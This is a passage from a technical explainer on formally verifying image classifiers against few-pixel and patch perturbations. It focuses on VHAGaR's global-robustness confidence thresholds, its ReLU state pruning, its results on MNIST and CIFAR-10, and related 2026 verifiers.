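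A second weakness of step 3 is that it checks only the point where the predicted class loses the most confidence. Suppose one change leaves three classes with confidences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, while another leaves them with 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first change lowers the confidence in the predicted class further, but only the second alters the classification. The program would check only the first and wrongly raise the lower limit. Checking the class at every grid point would avoid this error without further evaluations. The current lower limits come from a thorough search and are not proofs in the sense used for Calzone or FocusBranch.

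### From the test set to a new image

Even if the radii were exact, their average would not guarantee a minimum radius for any single image. An average of 2.1 could mean that 70 of 100 images withstand three changed pixels and the other 30 do not withstand even one, and a new image could belong to either group. In the version published in 2019, Ruan and colleagues describe the test images as independent samples from a distribution. Under that assumption, the average only estimates the mean radius of images from that distribution.

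Sampling can support a stronger statistical claim. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) draw enough samples to form an ε-net, a set with at least one point in every sufficiently probable region of a chosen kind, and then check local robustness at each sample. The number of samples does not depend on the number of pixels or classes, so the method suits large networks. A few-pixel verifier could presumably do the local checks, but the guarantee for unseen images would still be probabilistic.

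### A proof above a confidence threshold

A deterministic claim about every input needs a restriction, because any useful classifier has inputs close to a boundary between two classes, where a tiny change is enough to alter the result. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, therefore cover only inputs that the network classifies with a confidence of at least δ. They measure confidence by the smallest margin. For a class $c$ and a given type of change, the network is δ-globally robust if

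$$\min_{j \neq c} m_j(x) \ge \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \min_{j \neq c} m_j(x') > 0$$

for every input $x$ and every permitted altered version $x'$. Their verifier, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest δ for which this holds. Afterwards, certifying a new image takes one evaluation of the network: if its smallest margin is at least δ, the image is safe.

Nobody has a formal description of all images of a 3, so the claim covers every combination of pixel values, including noise that resembles no digit. These meaningless inputs can raise the threshold above what real images would require.

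MILP solvers cannot handle a condition that must hold for every input, so VHAGaR instead searches for the most confident input that the network can misclassify after a permitted change. The smallest safe δ lies just above the confidence of this input. If the solver runs out of time, it returns lower and upper limits for this δ, and the upper limit is a valid threshold.

The program encodes the network twice, once for $x$ and once for $x'$, in the same way as the single-image MILP. Each ReLU now has two binary variables, which squares the number of combinations of binary values. The bounds on the neurons are also looser than for a single image, because no pixel has a known value.

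### Ruling out ReLU states

The two copies receive nearly the same image, and VHAGaR uses this to reduce the search. In an example from Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, an attacker turns the top left pixel of a 4 by 4 image black. The first layer has four neurons, each connected to one quarter of the image. Three of them are not connected to the altered pixel, so each has the same value in both copies, and the two copies can share one binary variable for it.

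The fourth neuron reads the pixel with a weight of 1. Blackening can only lower a pixel's value, so this neuron's input is never higher in the altered copy than in the clean one. Its ReLU cannot be off in the clean copy and on in the altered copy. The second layer has two neurons, which read the fourth neuron's output with weights of 1 and −1. The sign of the difference carries over to the first of these and reverses for the second:

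| Neuron | Input after blackening | Possible states, clean/altered |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, reads the pixel | Lower or equal | off/off, on/off, on/on |
| First layer, other three | Equal | off/off, on/on |
| Second layer, weight 1 | Lower or equal | off/off, on/off, on/on |
| Second layer, weight −1 | Higher or equal | off/off, off/on, on/on |

The six ReLUs have 12 binary variables and 4,096 combinations of states. The relations in the table leave $2^3 \times 3^3 = 216$.

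If a neuron receives influences in both directions, the signs of the weights do not determine whether its value rises or falls. VHAGaR then compares the neuron's bounds in the two copies and, if necessary, solves small additional optimization problems to find the minimum and maximum possible difference.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measured the effect on a convolutional MNIST network with 550 neurons. For an attacker who blackens a 3 by 3 square near the centre, the program with these relations took 0.9 minutes to find the exact threshold, which was 9 per cent of the highest confidence the network can reach. Without them, the solver had only narrowed the threshold to between 4 and 24 per cent after three hours. VHAGaR also runs an attack that searches for inputs the network classifies confidently but gets wrong once they are perturbed, which gives the solver a good lower limit on the threshold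 from the start. In this test, the attack saved no further time.

### Thresholds for squares of pixels

VHAGaR handles two kinds of change to a small group of pixels. An occlusion blackens a square, and a patch changes each pixel in a square by up to a chosen amount. If this amount is 1, the pixels in the square can take any values, so the patch defines a box neighbourhood around every image at once. A patch can raise or lower each pixel, so all that is known in advance is that the pixels outside the square stay the same, and the signs of the changes inside it are unknown.

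The squares have a fixed position or a small range of positions. In one test, a 5 by 5 occlusion could start at any of 25 places. Single-pixel changes appear only in worked examples, and the smallest squares in the experiments are 3 by 3. A result for a square also covers changes to only some of its pixels, because each pixel may keep its original value.

The table gives the upper limit of the threshold for patches with arbitrary values near the centre of the image. All figures are percentages of the highest confidence the network can reach for the class, averaged over pairs of original and target classes. The last column shows the highest confidence of any image in the dataset.

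| Network | Neurons | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 | 9 × 9 | Most confident image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, trained on attacks | 100 | 62 | 85 | 93 | 73 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 13 | 27 | 36 | 30 |
| MNIST, larger convolutional | 2,077 | 13 | 28 | 61 | 42 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 11 | 19 | 53 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664 | 22 | 34 | 62 | 43 |

On all five networks, the average threshold for 9 by 9 patches is higher than the confidence of any real image, so the guarantee is correct but of little practical use. For 3 by 3 patches, the threshold is low enough for the guarantee to cover confident images. These runs took less than ten minutes per pair of classes on the grey-scale networks. On the CIFAR-10 network they took 51 minutes on average, and the lower limit for the 3 by 3 patch was still only 14 per cent.

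Testing images one by one makes a network look more robust than checking all possible inputs does. In tests of 70,000 dataset images on the MNIST network with 550 neurons, a 3 by 3 patch could cause an image to be misclassified only when its confidence was 6 per cent or lower. VHAGaR found that the true threshold across all inputs was 13 per cent. Some of this difference may come from inputs that do not look like digits.

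### Arbitrary sets of t pixels

No published verifier appears to give a deterministic guarantee for all images of a class against changes to arbitrary sets of t pixels when t is 2 or more. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen define their task as local robustness, for one image at a time, as do Deng and colleagues.

One of the VHAGaR experiments comes close for t = 1. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen divided the MNIST image into 49 squares of 4 by 4 pixels and, for images classified as 0, calculated a confidence threshold for arbitrary changes to each square. Since every pixel belongs to one of these squares, an image classified as 0 withstands any change to a single pixel if its confidence reaches the highest of the 49 thresholds. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do not draw this conclusion themselves.

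The same idea extends to pairs of pixels, because any two pixels lie in the union of two squares. There are 1,176 such unions, with 32 pixels each. If each union took as long as a 3 by 3 patch on the network with 550 neurons, one class with nine rivals would take about six days. But the thresholds would probably be high, because the program would let all 32 pixels change instead of two.

The exact property is easy to write as one program by reusing the pixel switches of the single-image MILP, with $-s_i \le x'_i - x_i \le s_i$ for pixel values between 0 and 1. Solving the program is harder. Any pixel might change, so no neuron is certain to stay equal in both copies, and VHAGaR can no longer use the relations that made its search fast.

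Two verifiers from 2026 improve the general technique, but for small changes to the input instead of few-pixel attacks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) bounds the two copies of the network and their difference together, layer by layer. Its tool, TwoSafe, handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs in a layer or six layers of 50, compared with 15 ReLUs for the earlier verifier for the same type of property. VHAGaR had already handled 2,077 neurons, but with a different measure of confidence and other kinds of change. Athavale and colleagues also weaken the property, requiring the two classifications to agree only if both are confident, which makes sense where a person reviews the uncertain cases.

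*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a verifier that splits the problem by the sign of the difference between two matching neurons. VHAGaR uses this sign when it can establish which one holds, whereas SABRE tries both. Suppose the inputs of two matching ReLUs differ by somewhere between −1 and 1. Without a split, the linear bounds allow the outputs to differ by up to 0.5 even when the inputs are equal. With a split, they allow no difference when the inputs are equal. SABRE is incomplete, and it bounds how much an output can change rather than checking whether the class changes.

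Few-pixel verification could supply the missing starting point for such methods. If two images differ in at most t pixels, a first-layer neuron's input changes between them by at most the sum of its t largest absolute weights. Chiang and colleagues used the same sum as a bound for single images, where it is loose. Over all pairs of images it is exact, because some pair has each of those pixels at opposite ends of its range.
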